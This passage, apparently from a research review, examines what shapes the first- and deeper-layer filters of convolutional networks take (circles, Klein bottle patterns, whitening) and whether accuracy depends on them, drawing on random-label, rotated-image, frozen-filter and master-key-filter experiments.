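A network trained on random labels can only memorise which image has which label, because the images in a class share no pattern that would help to recognise it. Its first layer still develops nearly the same profile as with true labels, so usefulness for recognising objects can't explain the profile. Chowers and Weiss add that deep networks perform about as well with a random, frozen first layer as with a trained one.

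The task can still matter if the labels depend directly on small patterns. In another experiment, Chowers and Weiss ranked the CIFAR-10 images by how much of the 15th pattern they contained and divided them into ten equal classes. The correlation between the profile for these labels and the profile for random labels fell to around 0. Ordinary labels have little effect because a 3 × 3 patch contains almost no information about whether an image shows a dog or a ship.

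However, an energy profile is much less detailed than a point cloud. Suppose one layer contains edges at every orientation, while in another half the filters are the x gradient and half are the y gradient. Both layers have the same profile, since each gradient has an average squared strength of 1/2, but the filters in the first form a circle and those in the second form two clusters. The random-label result therefore shows that the labels hardly affect how strong each pattern is, but it doesn't directly show that they leave a circle unchanged. Gogulapati's fully connected networks did have different total loop lifetimes with correct and random labels, although there were too few networks for a significant result.

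### Why filters stop matching the images

To explain why the profiles agree, Chowers and Weiss analysed a much simpler network. It has one convolutional layer, no ReLU, and an output that averages the responses of all the filters at all positions. Let λ_i be the strength of pattern i in the training patches, meaning the square root of its average squared amount. If the starting weights are very small, then after t iterations at learning rate η

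e_i is proportional to |1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t| / λ_i

The labels do not appear in the formula because Chowers and Weiss assume that the labels are uncorrelated with the amount of each pattern in a patch. They checked this assumption for CIFAR-10 and ten classes of ImageNet and found correlations close to zero.

Suppose the images contain a coarse pattern of strength 10, a medium one of strength 3 and a fine one of strength 1, and the learning rate is 0.001. Each row of the table is scaled so that its largest value is 1.

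| | Coarse | Medium | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength in the images | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| In the filters after 1 iteration | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| In the filters after 100 iterations | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| In the filters after 10,000 iterations | 0.1 | 0.33 | 1 |

At first, the filters match the images exactly, because the network learns strong patterns fastest. But a strong pattern needs only a small weight to have a given effect on the output, so the weights for weaker patterns eventually become larger. With unlimited training, each pattern's strength in the filters is inversely proportional to its strength in the images, λ_i. The layer then whitens the images, so its responses at different positions are no longer correlated.

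Real networks partly behave this way. Chowers and Weiss found that colour values 10 pixels apart had a correlation above 0.5. Random filters left this nearly unchanged, while a trained first layer reduced it to around 0.2. The formula's profiles also correlated with those of trained networks, at 0.90 for ImageNet, 0.94 for CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for CelebA, compared with 0.1 for random weights. These figures slightly overstate the fit because Chowers and Weiss chose the value of t that worked best for each network. The formula also assumes that different patches of an image are uncorrelated, which their own measurements contradict.

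To test the influence of the images directly, researchers multiplied the amount of one pattern in every patch by a constant, without changing the labels. The first layer's profile changed as the formula predicts, with both correct and random labels. So the images affect the filters, but how they do so depends on how long training lasts.

Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, reach a similar conclusion about a linear network that reconstructs its input instead of classifying it. The network learns each pattern at a rate proportional to the pattern's strength in the images, so it becomes sensitive to strong patterns first. With unlimited training, it would represent all patterns equally. In the theory of the classifier, the filters also favour strong patterns at the start of training, but by the end they favour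 the weakest.

The formula might also explain why a circle can break up during training. In small grey patches, after the mean is removed, the two gradients are usually the strongest patterns and lines are weaker. The gradients should dominate the filters early on, and lines should gain on them later. In the grey CIFAR-10 networks, the first-layer circle did give way to patterns that Carlsson and Gabrielsson compare to the secondary circles, which contain lines. But this explanation is only a conjecture, and it does not fit the colour networks. Their first layer regained its circle, while under the formula a weaker pattern can only gain on a stronger one.

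The linear network also cannot produce a circle. Its output depends on every filter in the same way, so training adds the same numbers to each one, and the cloud of filters moves without changing shape. A circle can form only if filters move in different directions. They can do so in a real network because later layers use each channel differently. The theory therefore explains how strong the gradients are, but not why a network has edge filters at many orientations.

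### The same patterns in deeper layers

Random labels also made little difference to the filters' main patterns in the deeper layers that Guth and Ménard studied. These patterns, the eigenvectors of the filters' covariance, were nearly the same at every depth and for three image collections. They hardly depended on filter size either. VGG-11 networks trained on ImageNet with 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 filters developed matching sets, although the patterns became slightly wider with depth and the first layer had a different set.

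Guth and Ménard shrank ImageNet's photographs to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of the CIFAR images, to compare ImageNet with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They conclude from the random-label result that networks can mostly learn these patterns without labels.

They judged the similarity of the patterns by eye, and some of it would arise from symmetry alone. If neither rotating every filter by a quarter turn nor mirroring it changes the statistics of a 3 × 3 population, two of the nine eigenvectors are the same whatever the images are. One compares the pixels above and below the centre with those to its left and right, and the other compares the two diagonals. Two unrelated networks could therefore share some of their main patterns just because their filters have these symmetries.

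Whether a circle appears depends on how strong each pattern is, and those strengths varied between layers. So Guth and Ménard's result is compatible with a circle appearing in only some layers.

### 1.4 billion filters

Guth and Ménard compared only collections of ordinary photographs. *CNN Filter DB* covers a much wider range of images, including medical scans, seismic data, astronomy and computer-generated fractals. It contains 1,464,797,156 3 × 3 spatial filters from 647 publicly available networks trained on 71 datasets for 11 kinds of task.

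To compare two groups of filters, the researchers first divide each filter by its largest absolute weight. They then express the filters as mixtures of principal components and compare how the amounts of each component are distributed in the two groups. The shift between the groups is

D = Σ_i a_i · [ KL(P_i, Q_i) + KL(Q_i, P_i) ]

where P_i and Q_i are the distributions of component i, a_i is its share of the total variance, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. D is zero when all the distributions match.

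The shifts between most visual categories, and between most tasks, were small. The medical networks were exceptions, but many of their layers contained mostly filters close to zero, which suggests that the networks were too large for their task. The networks trained on fractals also stood out, though less clearly. Among the tasks, the biggest outliers were GAN discriminators, which learn to tell real images from generated ones. Their filters looked nearly random. The researchers attribute most of the shifts to such sparse or repetitive filters rather than to real differences in structure.

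Retraining ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights shifted the distribution of filters by less than 0.00053, while the shifts for MobileNetV2 reached 0.026. The random start therefore has little effect on the distribution, but the size of the effect depends on the architecture.

Gavrikov and Keuper's *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (2022) used an earlier version of the database, with 391 networks and about 525 million filters. It found the largest shifts between individual architectures. Within one family of networks trained for the same task, shifts were negligible and mostly independent of the images, which suggests that the architecture matters more than the dataset. It also found higher shifts between tasks, even with related architectures and the same data, which makes the later paper's finding about tasks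 less certain.

Neither paper reports a controlled experiment. The networks happened to be available, and 355 of the 647 are ImageNet classifiers. All the networks in the handwriting category are too large for their task, so one cannot tell whether the handwriting or the networks' size makes their filters different.

The measure D also cannot detect a circle, because it compares one component at a time. When points are spread evenly around a circle, the amounts of the x and y gradients are each most often close to their maximum or minimum. If we keep both distributions but choose the two amounts independently, the points fill a square and crowd into its four corners. D between this square and the circle is zero, so low shifts across 71 datasets do not establish that all the populations have the same topology.

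### Neither the labels nor one dataset

The results with random labels suggest that the filters' main patterns depend more on the images than on the task. But the filters are also similar across very different kinds of images, although one might expect medical scans and holiday photographs to give different shapes if the images determine the shape. The filters therefore do not identify any one dataset.

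The architecture and the training procedure may largely determine the shape of the filter set. Alternatively, the shape may reflect statistics that nearly all images share. In most images, neighbouring pixels have similar brightness, so coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones. A scan and a photograph can share this property even though they show different things.

For the first layer, Chowers and Weiss's experiment supports the second explanation, because when they strengthened one pattern, and so changed this common property, the filters changed too. Their formula also implies that if all patterns were equally strong in the images, they would be equally strong in the filters. A dataset can therefore affect the filters greatly without researchers noticing, if they compare it only with other datasets of the same general kind.

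### What copying does not explain

Carlsson and Gabrielsson think that trained networks generally reflect the density of patches in natural images. But several of the founding results do not fit a plain copying account:

- **The missing circle.** Networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs in colour have a primary circle in their first layer, and those trained on the same photographs in grey do not. Converting a photograph to grey leaves most of its edges in place.
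- **The strange circle.** Networks without max-pooling learned from the same colour photographs as the others, but their strongest circle matches none of the circles in image patches.
- **The break-up.** The first-layer circle formed and then broke up within a single training run, while the images and the architecture stayed the same.
- **The bullseyes.** These patterns appear in deeper layers but do not belong to the Klein bottle model.

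The break-up is the clearest evidence that the training procedure matters, since nothing else changed. The missing circle is harder to interpret, because switching from colour to grey changes the images but also reduces the number of spatial filters in each first-layer kernel from three to one. The strange circle suggests that architecture has an effect, though those networks also had fewer layers and less training.

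The bullseyes appear in deep layers, so they may not be evidence against copying. A deep layer's input is the responses of the layer before it, and small patches of those responses may have different common patterns from patches of pixels. The filters might then be copying patterns in their own input rather than in the photographs. One could test this by applying the analysis that found the three circles to patches of a layer's responses and comparing the result with the next layer's filters.

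Even on this version, the architecture affects the result, because it determines what each layer receives. In *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021), for example, the network has an extra filtering layer before the usual first one, and the usual first layer then contains only filters tuned to an orientation. Without the extra layer, it contains both oriented filters and round, blob-like ones.

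### Changing the orientations in the images

The most direct test of the images' role is to change which orientations they contain while keeping the architecture, labels and training procedure the same. Testing whether the primary circle depends on the images requires images in which some orientations are rare. Rotating the images is not enough, because the circle contains edges at every orientation and any rotation maps it onto itself. Rotation can only show whether the crowded parts of the circle and the two secondary circles move.

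| Training images | Prediction if the images determine the shape | Prediction if the pixel grid determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Upright photographs | secondary circles of horizontal and vertical patterns | the same |
| Photographs rotated by 45° | secondary circles of diagonal patterns | horizontal and vertical patterns |
| Images with mostly horizontal and vertical edges | separate clusters, or a circle with large gaps | the same circle as before |
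| Images with all orientations equally common | an even circle | a circle crowded at horizontal and vertical |

Several groups have run experiments of this kind, but they measured which orientations units prefer or distinguish best, rather than the shape of the filter population.

The simplest case is MotionNet, the network in *But Still It Moves* (Rideaux and Welchman, 2020), which was trained to judge the speed and direction of moving images. Its single convolutional layer has 128 kernels and reads pixels directly. The training images moved in eight directions equally often, but after training on natural photographs, more units preferred horizontal and vertical movement than diagonal movement. After training on the same photographs rotated by 45°, more units preferred diagonal movement.

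Rideaux and Welchman then replaced the photographs with moving dots. Round dots have no dominant orientation, and the units' preferences became even. Dots stretched along the horizontal and vertical axes brought back the original bias, and diagonally stretched dots produced a diagonal one. Rideaux and Welchman trained ten networks on each set of images. Comparing the three kinds of dots comes closest to the ideal experiment, because only the shape of the dots changed while the architecture, the task and the directions of movement stayed the same. But the units' preferences among eight directions are too coarse to show whether their filters form a loop.

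Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set statistics*, used a much larger network, VGG-16. They trained twelve copies on ImageNet, four with the photographs upright, four with them rotated by 22.5° and four with them rotated by 45°. A circular mask hid the photographs' straight borders, which would otherwise have rotated with them. In the middle and deep layers, each group of networks was best at distinguishing orientations close to those most common in its own training images, and had more units tuned to those orientations.

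The first few layers showed little or no bias, which makes the result hard to apply to first-layer filters. Henderson and Serences suggest that their test images were partly responsible, because they contained mostly coarse patterns and early units see only a small part of the image. When they tested an ordinary pretrained VGG-16 with fine stripes, many first-layer units preferred horizontal or vertical stripes.

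Benjamin and colleagues found that a network's design, as well as its training images, can make it more sensitive to horizontal and vertical orientations. After training on photographs rotated by 45°, their networks became more sensitive to diagonal orientations but kept some of their extra sensitivity to horizontal and vertical. They traced what remained to pooling with overlapping windows, which samples the rows and columns of the grid unevenly. The networks that Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson trained on CIFAR-10 also pool with overlapping windows, so some of the horizontal and vertical structure in their filters could come from the pooling.

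To avoid the effect of the pixel grid, Benjamin and colleagues also tested colour. They shifted every hue in ImageNet by 90° around the colour wheel and trained ResNet18 on the altered images. The hues to which the network was most sensitive shifted correspondingly. The grid does not bias the network toward any hue, so this is clearer evidence that a network's sensitivities follow its images.

The effect also appears outside classifiers. *The development of active binocular vision under normal and alternate rearing conditions* describes a model of how two-eyed vision develops. With normal input, more of the model's units are tuned to vertical and horizontal orientations than to others, and altered input changes this distribution.

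Together, these experiments make it likely that the images determine how densely filters cluster around each orientation on a circle. They do not show whether the circle would disappear if the images lacked some orientations. A topological test could use the filters from such experiments. For example, the second layers of each group of four networks in Henderson and Serences's study contain 16,384 spatial filters in total.

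### When every orientation is equally common

Images with no preferred orientation introduce another difficulty. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* that when rotating the data doesn't change its statistics, networks that work equally well can appear to represent the data differently.

Their simplest example has four ReLU units with preferred orientations 90° apart, all offset by an angle φ. When φ is 0°, stimuli at 0° and 90° each activate a different single unit. When φ is 45°, each stimulus activates two units with strength 0.71, one of which they share. The similarity between the responses, measured by their dot product, rises from 0 to 0.5, but one can still recover the stimulus perfectly for every φ.

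The same thing happened in networks that learned to reconstruct a handwritten character at 180 rotations. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 of them and examined those with 15 active units. The offset φ correlated strongly with the similarity of the responses to two nearby rotations (0.76), but not with the reconstruction error (0.03). CKA, a popular score for comparing networks, fell as the difference between two networks' offsets grew (a correlation of −0.91). Someone using CKA to compare networks trained on different images could mistake a difference in offset for an effect of the images.

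Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth studied responses, not filter populations. A barcode of the weights avoids this particular problem, because the offset moves the four filters around the circle without changing the distances between them. The problem still affects the shift D in *CNN Filter DB*. At an offset of 0°, the four filters contain the x gradient in amounts 1, 0, −1 and 0. At 45°, each amount is 0.71 or −0.71, so D registers a difference.

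Pooling filters from many networks creates a more serious problem for topology. In one of Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth's simulations, training gathered the weights of 15 units into four directions 90° apart, and this set of directions kept drifting around the circle as training continued. If 100 networks each had four such clusters, rotated by a random angle, their pooled filters would fill the circle. The barcode would have one long bar, indicating a loop, even though no single network had learned more than four orientations.

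Upright photographs make this less likely, because horizontal and vertical edges are more common in them and give every network the same preferred directions. The risk is greatest with images designed to have no preferred orientation, which the experiment needs. Researchers would therefore have to look for the circle in each network separately, using layers wide enough to supply several hundred filters.

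## Does a network's performance depend on the shapes of its filters?

A network whose filters form a circle may not need that shape to perform well. Researchers can test this by fixing some of the filters before training, either to points on the circle or to something else, and measuring how accurate the network becomes. In several experiments, filters fixed to the circle help small networks. But many larger networks do almost as well with random filters if they can learn how to combine them.

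### A first layer fixed to the circle

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson trained three versions of their two-layer network on MNIST. In one, the 64 first-layer filters were fixed to points on the primary circle. In another, they were fixed to random numbers, and in the third, they were learned. After 40,000 iterations, all three versions classified about 99% of the MNIST test images correctly, so the choice of first-layer filters made little difference to accuracy on MNIST itself.

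The researchers then tested the same networks, without further training, on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They converted the photographs to greyscale and shrank them to the size of the MNIST images.

| First layer | Accuracy on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Fixed to the primary circle | 28% |
| Fixed to random numbers | 12% |
| Learned | 11% |
| No network, always answering "1" | 19.6% |

The first three figures are averages over three training runs, and the paper doesn't report how much the runs differed. The last is the accuracy of always guessing 1, the most common digit, which appears in 5,099 of the 26,032 SVHN test images. The random and learned versions do worse than this baseline. The version with the fixed circle beats it by about 8 percentage points but still gets nearly three quarters of the images wrong.

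It is less clear that the circle itself is responsible. Networks of this design develop a primary circle of their own when they learn from MNIST, and they still score 11%. Having a circle among the densest filters is therefore not enough. In the fixed version, every filter lies on the circle, and this has a side effect. If a patch gives the response g_x to the x gradient and g_y to the y gradient, its response to the filter at angle θ is

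g_x cos θ + g_y sin θ

All 64 responses at each position therefore depend on two numbers. Overall brightness also doesn't affect the layer's output, except at the image borders, because each filter's weights add to zero. Random and learned filters usually respond to brightness. MNIST digits are always white on black, while house numbers come in many shades, so insensitivity to brightness could explain much of the gain. Freezing random filters after subtracting their means would test this.

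Another control would have only four filters, the x gradient, the y gradient and their negatives. The ReLU removes negative responses, but subtracting the outputs of opposite filters recovers the original value, since g_x = ReLU(g_x) − ReLU(−g_x). The four filters therefore pass on all the information that 64 evenly spaced filters do, but their loop has a lifetime of only 0.59, compared with about 1.67 for the 64. If the four-filter network did just as well on SVHN, performance would not depend on the loop's lifetime.

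### Loop length and accuracy

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson think that a network's performance does depend on the shapes of its filters. They argue that the filters reflect the network's hypothesis about the task. In the spirit of Occam's razor, they consider it unlikely that a network would learn a simple, strong structure that works only for its own training images. A long-lived loop should therefore indicate that the network generalises well.

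To test this, they compared networks trained on MNIST with networks trained on SVHN, which has more varied images. The SVHN networks reached about 85% accuracy on SVHN test images and 54% on MNIST, while the MNIST networks did much worse on SVHN. As predicted, the loop in the SVHN networks' first-layer filters also persisted longer, with a lifetime of 1.27 against 1.10. Both lifetimes were measured on the densest 10% of the filters at k = 100.

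This comparison covers only two datasets, which differ in many ways besides the lifetime of the loop. A network trained on varied photographs might transfer better to clean digits regardless of its filters' shapes. The networks with the longer loop were also less accurate on their own test images (85% versus 99%), presumably because SVHN is harder, so loop lifetime is not a general measure of accuracy across datasets.

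They also plotted the longest lifetime and the test accuracy over the course of training, for MNIST and for SVHN, and took the plots as evidence of a connection. But any quantity that rises during training will correlate with accuracy, and many things change as a network trains, including the size of its weights and their distance from their starting values. It would be more informative to train many networks for the same number of iterations and check whether those with longer-lived loops are more accurate. Some of the researchers' other results also count against a strong connection. For example, their networks for grey CIFAR-10 images learned to classify photographs without a significant circle in the first layer.

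In another experiment, instead of fixing the first layer, they gave networks the responses of 64 fixed filters as extra input. They calculated these responses for every 3 × 3 patch and attached them to the patch's central pixel. Filters from the primary circle improved SVHN accuracy the most during training, followed by filters from the Klein bottle and then random ones. With the circle filters, training was twice as fast on MNIST and 3.5 times as fast on SVHN.

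The random filters are a good control because they add just as many channels. The network could calculate all of the extra input from the pixels, so the benefit is mainly that it learns sooner. This may be because the 64 extra channels all repeat the two gradients, which makes these patterns much stronger in the input. In the simple network that Chowers and Weiss analysed, the filters learn the strongest patterns first. If the same holds here, the speed-up depends on amplifying the gradients, and a few strong copies of each might work as well as a full circle.

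### Layers built on the circle and the Klein bottle

*Topological Deep Learning* extends the idea with two kinds of layer. In a "features" layer, the filters are fixed to points on the circle or the Klein bottle. In a "one" layer, training sets the weights, but each unit receives input only from units in the previous layer whose positions on the circle or the Klein bottle are close to its own.

The restricted layer is based on a hypothesis about connections, so it uses the labels missing from a filter population. It is also stricter than the circuits in InceptionV1, where early curve detectors inhibit later ones of the opposite orientation. The layer would remove those connections unless the permitted distance covered the whole circle.

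A network with a Klein features layer followed by a Klein one layer scored 30% on SVHN after training on MNIST. An ordinary network with the same number of layers and channels scored 10%, which the paper equates with random guessing. But always answering "1" would score 19.6%, so the Klein network beat a trivial answer by about 10 points. When trained on SVHN and tested on MNIST, the Klein network scored over 60%. The topological networks also transferred better between two collections of cat and dog photographs, though by a smaller margin.

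Networks with a Klein features layer had the clearest advantage when data were scarce. After training on only 1,000 images, they were more accurate than ordinary networks, with larger gains on SVHN and USPS, a set of low-resolution handwritten digits, than on MNIST. This is plausible, because a network that starts with good filters has less left to learn from the few examples it gets.

A further experiment added noise to the MNIST training images, with a different average level for each digit. The ordinary network learned to use the noise as a clue to the digit and did badly on clean test images. All the topological networks did better, which the paper attributes to the fixed filters smoothing the noise. For circle filters, a simpler explanation is that their weights add up to zero, so they cancel the average noise level exactly. The weights of the Klein bottle's line patterns, as the paper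 defines them, do not add up to zero, so they cancel it only partly. This fits the finding that networks with circle filters learned slowly at first but ended up best at ignoring the noise. It also supports the suspicion that insensitivity to brightness contributes to the gains on SVHN.

The paper also compares the Klein filters with 16 Gabor filters, which are short wave patterns at different orientations. Researchers used Gabor filters in computer vision long before neural networks dominated the field. The Klein filters did about as well or better on all five image collections. Since the choice of Gabor filters was somewhat arbitrary, similar results suggest that much of the benefit comes from fixing reasonable oriented filters in advance, rather than from the exact shape of the Klein bottle.

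The largest test used UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 videos of human actions in 101 classes. The researchers replaced the first layer of a 12-layer ResNet with fixed Klein bottle patches that stay still, move or rotate over time. After 100 passes through the data, this network's accuracy was 70%, compared with 55% for the ordinary version. Neither network had been trained on other videos first, so this is another case of a network with little data for a difficult task.

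Later work extends these layers but adds little evidence about why they help. *From Classical to Topological Neural Networks Under Uncertainty* (Dayton, Bou Hamdan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that combines circle layers with final layers that learn a probability distribution for each weight. The paper reports that this network classified images more accurately than ordinary networks and than networks with only one of the two changes, but it gives no figures.

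*Reparameterization through Coverings and Topological Weight Priors* proposes learning which parts of the Klein bottle are most useful. A generative model would learn a smooth distribution of filters over the surface, and new networks would use it as a prior (an assumption made before seeing any data about which weights are likely). The paper tests the generative model only on artificial images of circles. Learning the Klein bottle filters themselves proved difficult, so the proposal has yet to show any effect on a classifier's accuracy.

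### Freezing random filters

If a network needs filters of a particular shape, it should perform badly with random ones. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) tested this on a range of standard classifiers in *The Power of Linear Combinations*. They froze every filter larger than 1 × 1 at its random starting values and trained everything else.

| Classifiers | Images | Accuracy lost by freezing |
|---|---|---|
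| ResNet-50, ResNet-101, Wide-ResNet-50x2, MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 1.6 to 1.9 points |
| ResNet-14, ResNet-18, ResNet-20, ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | at least 16 points |
| ResNet-50 and several related or mobile designs | ImageNet | 3.21 to 8.19 points |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 35.34 points |

The classifiers that lose little performance have a 1 × 1 convolution after each spatial one. A 1 × 1 convolution calculates weighted sums of the channels at each position separately. These weights remained trainable, so the networks could still learn to combine the outputs of the frozen filters.

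The large losses in the other classifiers do not show that those networks need filters of a certain shape. In ResNet-18, nearly all the weights belong to 3 × 3 kernels, which determine both the patterns a unit responds to and how it mixes its input channels, so freezing them removes most of the network's ability to learn. The classifiers with 1 × 1 convolutions come closer to isolating the effect of shape, because they can still learn to mix channels.

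Chowers and Weiss found that deep networks do well with a frozen first layer. The ability to mix channels later may also explain this. A later 3 × 3 layer can act as a 1 × 1 convolution by using only the central weights of its filters, so deeper networks have more opportunities to recombine the first layer's outputs.

### Stored filters and effective filters

Gavrikov and Keuper explain their result with a short lemma. Let w₁, w₂, … be the kernels of a spatial convolution, and let a₁, a₂, … be the weights that a unit in the following 1 × 1 convolution gives to their outputs. With ∗ for convolution and x for the input,

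Σ_j a_j (w_j ∗ x) = (Σ_j a_j w_j) ∗ x

Because convolution is linear, applying each kernel separately and then adding the results (the left side) gives the same answer as adding the kernels first and applying their sum (the right side).

Suppose a layer reads one channel and has two frozen filters that look random:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3, 1, 2 | 0, −1, 1 | 2, 0, −1 |
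| Q | 2, 1, 3 | −1, −1, 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Q − P | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |

A unit whose 1 × 1 weights are −1 for P and 1 for Q detects a vertical edge. The network still stores the filters P and Q, but the unit responds to the pattern Q − P, which is its effective filter.

Nine random 3 × 3 filters are almost always linearly independent, so any 3 × 3 filter can be written as a weighted sum of them. Nine frozen random filters, followed by 64 suitable units in the next step, could therefore produce a complete primary circle of effective filters, even though a barcode of the stored filters would be computed from only nine random points. Conversely, a 1 × 1 convolution can combine stored edge filters into patterns that are not edges.

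The lemma makes barcodes of stored weights hard to interpret in networks with 1 × 1 convolutions. It is less of a problem for the founding results, because the small networks and the VGG networks that Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson studied have no 1 × 1 convolutions between their 3 × 3 layers.

In most real networks, normalisation and a ReLU come between the spatial convolution and the 1 × 1 convolution, so the lemma holds only approximately. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore built networks without these steps. Where a network would have a spatial convolution with c output channels, they used one with cE output channels, followed directly by a 1 × 1 convolution that combines these into c channels. The expansion factor E controls how many frozen kernels are available.

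They tried this on ImageNet with ResNet-18d, a variant of ResNet-18, with one training run for each setting:

| Design | Frozen random filters | Learned filters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.85% | 72.60% |
| E = 1 | 61.28% | 71.82% |
| E = 8 | 71.30% | 71.88% |
| E = 64 | 72.46% | 71.94% |

The lemma helps to explain these numbers. In a layer with c input and c output channels, each kernel has 9c weights, so any kernel can be built by combining 9c independent ones. The layer has cE frozen kernels, so from E = 9 onwards they can almost certainly be combined into any kernel that ordinary training could find. At E = 8, the network is just short of this point and nearly as accurate as the original.

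With enough combinations, freezing the filters can help. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 with E = 128 averaged 91.89% accuracy over four runs with frozen filters, compared with 91.39% with learned filters and 91.60% for the original design. The frozen network was also more robust to small adversarial changes to the images. With E = 128, the frozen and learned versions can represent the same functions, so the difference must come from training. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that frozen filters prevent overfitting because the combined filters cannot easily collapse into a few repeated patterns.

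However, the shapes of effective filters may still matter. The researchers also measured how varied the combined filters were, on a scale from 0 (all filters repeat one pattern) to 1 (random). The first layer's combined filters were close to random when there were few combinations, but with more combinations their variety fell to slightly below that of the original network. So the network used its frozen filters to build non-random ones. The measure does not show which patterns these were or whether they formed a circle, but a barcode of the combined filters could.

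Larger filters provide further evidence that shape matters. In repeats of the CIFAR-10 experiment with filters of up to 9 × 9 weights, the gap between frozen and learned filters grew with filter size, although more combinations again closed it. Learned large filters vary mostly near the centre and are almost constant further out. Random filters vary equally everywhere, and so do their combinations unless the network weights them very precisely. The frozen networks therefore produced blurrier versions of the learned filters. Performance here seems to depend mainly on where in the filter the weights vary, which has little to do with a circle of orientations.

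### A few fixed filters for every layer

Guth and Ménard built a network with a small set of chosen filters instead of random ones. They took the five strongest of the common patterns they had found in the filters of VGG networks, added their negatives, froze these ten filters, and applied all of them to every channel in every layer. Training could only adjust how each layer combined the results. They report that this design recovers most of the original network's performance, but give no figure.

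In this design, a ReLU comes between the filters and the 1 × 1 convolution, so the lemma does not apply directly. But each filter appears with its negative, and subtracting one response from the other after the ReLU recovers the filter's original response. So the network can still form any combination of the five patterns, as well as combinations that use the ReLU.

These networks have the same ten stored filters in every layer, whatever images or labels they are trained on. The filters' barcodes are therefore identical, and the networks differ only in how they mix channels. Guth and Ménard compared these mixing weights on a scale where 0 is the similarity expected by chance and 1 is the most one could expect between equivalent networks. Networks trained on different collections of photographs had similar mixing weights in many layers. But a network trained on ImageNet with correct labels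 and one trained with random labels scored only about 0.2. Two networks trained with different sets of random labels were much more alike, at least up to the fifth layer. So the task can greatly change what a network learns without changing its stored filters.

Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, studied an even smaller set in a much stronger classifier, ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. Its spatial convolutions are depthwise, which means that each channel has a single 7 × 7 filter of its own and the following 1 × 1 convolutions do all the mixing. Earlier work by Babaiee and others had grouped millions of such filters into a few clusters and then searched for the smallest set that would still work well. The result was eight "master key filters":

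- four off-centre filters that compare neighbouring positions
- two centred edge filters, one for each axis of the grid
- a blurred spot
- a sharpening filter, which strengthens a position relative to its surroundings

Lindeberg and colleagues also replaced the eight filters with idealised versions, calculated from formulas for blurring an image and taking differences between nearby positions.

| Spatial filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | Accuracy on ImageNet |
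|---|---|
| All learned | 82.79% |
| Eight master key filters, frozen | 82.695% |
| Eight idealised filters, frozen | 82.545% |

The largest loss is about a quarter of a percentage point. This is strong evidence that the network does not need a full circle of stored edge filters, since the eight include only two centred edge filters. The network can still detect edges at other orientations. If two channels carry the same feature f, and one has the horizontal edge filter D_x while the other has the vertical one D_y, a 1 × 1 convolution can calculate

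cos θ · (D_x ∗ f) + sin θ · (D_y ∗ f)

This is the response of an edge filter at angle θ. The range of orientations is then in the mixing weights, so analyzing the spatial filters would not reveal it.

Performance may depend on having a suitable set of basic patterns, but not on how the learned filters spread out between them. The eight master keys were found by searching for filters that work well, so the result does not show that any eight filters would do. In a depthwise layer, the 1 × 1 convolution can scale the pattern that a channel receives but cannot reshape it, so a network with poorly chosen filters would have to carry the same feature on several channels to build the required pattern.

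### New networks from the statistics of old ones

Guth and colleagues go further in their rainbow networks, where they replace the learned mixing weights with random ones that have the same covariance. The covariance describes which weights tend to occur together in the same unit.

Replacing every unit can work because of an averaging effect. Let φ(x) be the list of responses that a layer receives for image x, and let w₁, …, w_n be the weights of its n units. The similarity between the layer's responses to two images x and x′ is

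k(x, x′) = (1/n) Σ_j ReLU(w_j · φ(x)) · ReLU(w_j · φ(x′))

This is an average over units, so their order does not matter. If the units are independent draws from one distribution, the average approaches a fixed value as n grows, just as the average of a large poll hardly depends on who answered. For the first layer, Guth and colleagues prove that the expected squared error falls at least as fast as 1/n.

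Two sets of responses with the same similarities between all images can differ only by a rotation (which here may include a reflection). The next layer has to take this rotation into account. If A rotates the new responses φ_new onto the original ones φ, a unit with weights w should have the new weights Aᵀw, because

(Aᵀw) · φ_new = w · (A φ_new) ≈ w · φ

Without this alignment, the next layer would apply sensible weights to the wrong combinations of inputs. The full procedure is:

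1. Measure the covariance of the weights in each layer of the trained networks.
2. Draw a new first layer at random with the measured covariance.
3. Run images through it and find the rotation that best matches its responses to the original ones.
4. Rotate the next layer's covariance accordingly, draw that layer, and continue to the end.

On CIFAR-10, wide networks rebuilt in this way were about as accurate as the originals. Width matters because each layer adds random error, and these errors are small only when there are many units. In the general bound for deep networks, the squared error shrinks more slowly than 1/n.

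The covariance of whole units preserves information that a set of separate weights loses. Suppose two units each read two channels, and each connection is a single number. The units have weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in one layer, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in another. As unordered sets of separate weights, the layers are identical, because each contains 1, 1, −1 and −1.

The two layers have different covariances. In the layer with (1, 1) and (−1, −1), each unit's two weights are equal, so every new unit drawn with this covariance has the form (g, g) for some random number g and responds to the sum of the two channels. In the other layer, new units have the form (g, −g) and respond to the difference, which is zero when the channels are equal. The new units in each layer therefore do the same kind of calculation as the old ones, even though none of them is a copy.

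The same reasoning applies when each connection is a 3 × 3 filter. Units within a layer can be swapped if the next layer adapts, but the spatial filters within a unit cannot, because each one is applied to a different input channel.

Guth and colleagues say that a Gaussian rainbow model, based only on covariance, appears too restrictive for trained networks in general. It worked for networks whose spatial filters were fixed wavelets, which are small wave patterns chosen in advance. The experiment therefore did not test redrawing learned spatial filters. The procedure also requires images to find the rotations, so the covariances alone are not enough to rebuild the network.

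## When the shape of a population has settled a question about mechanism

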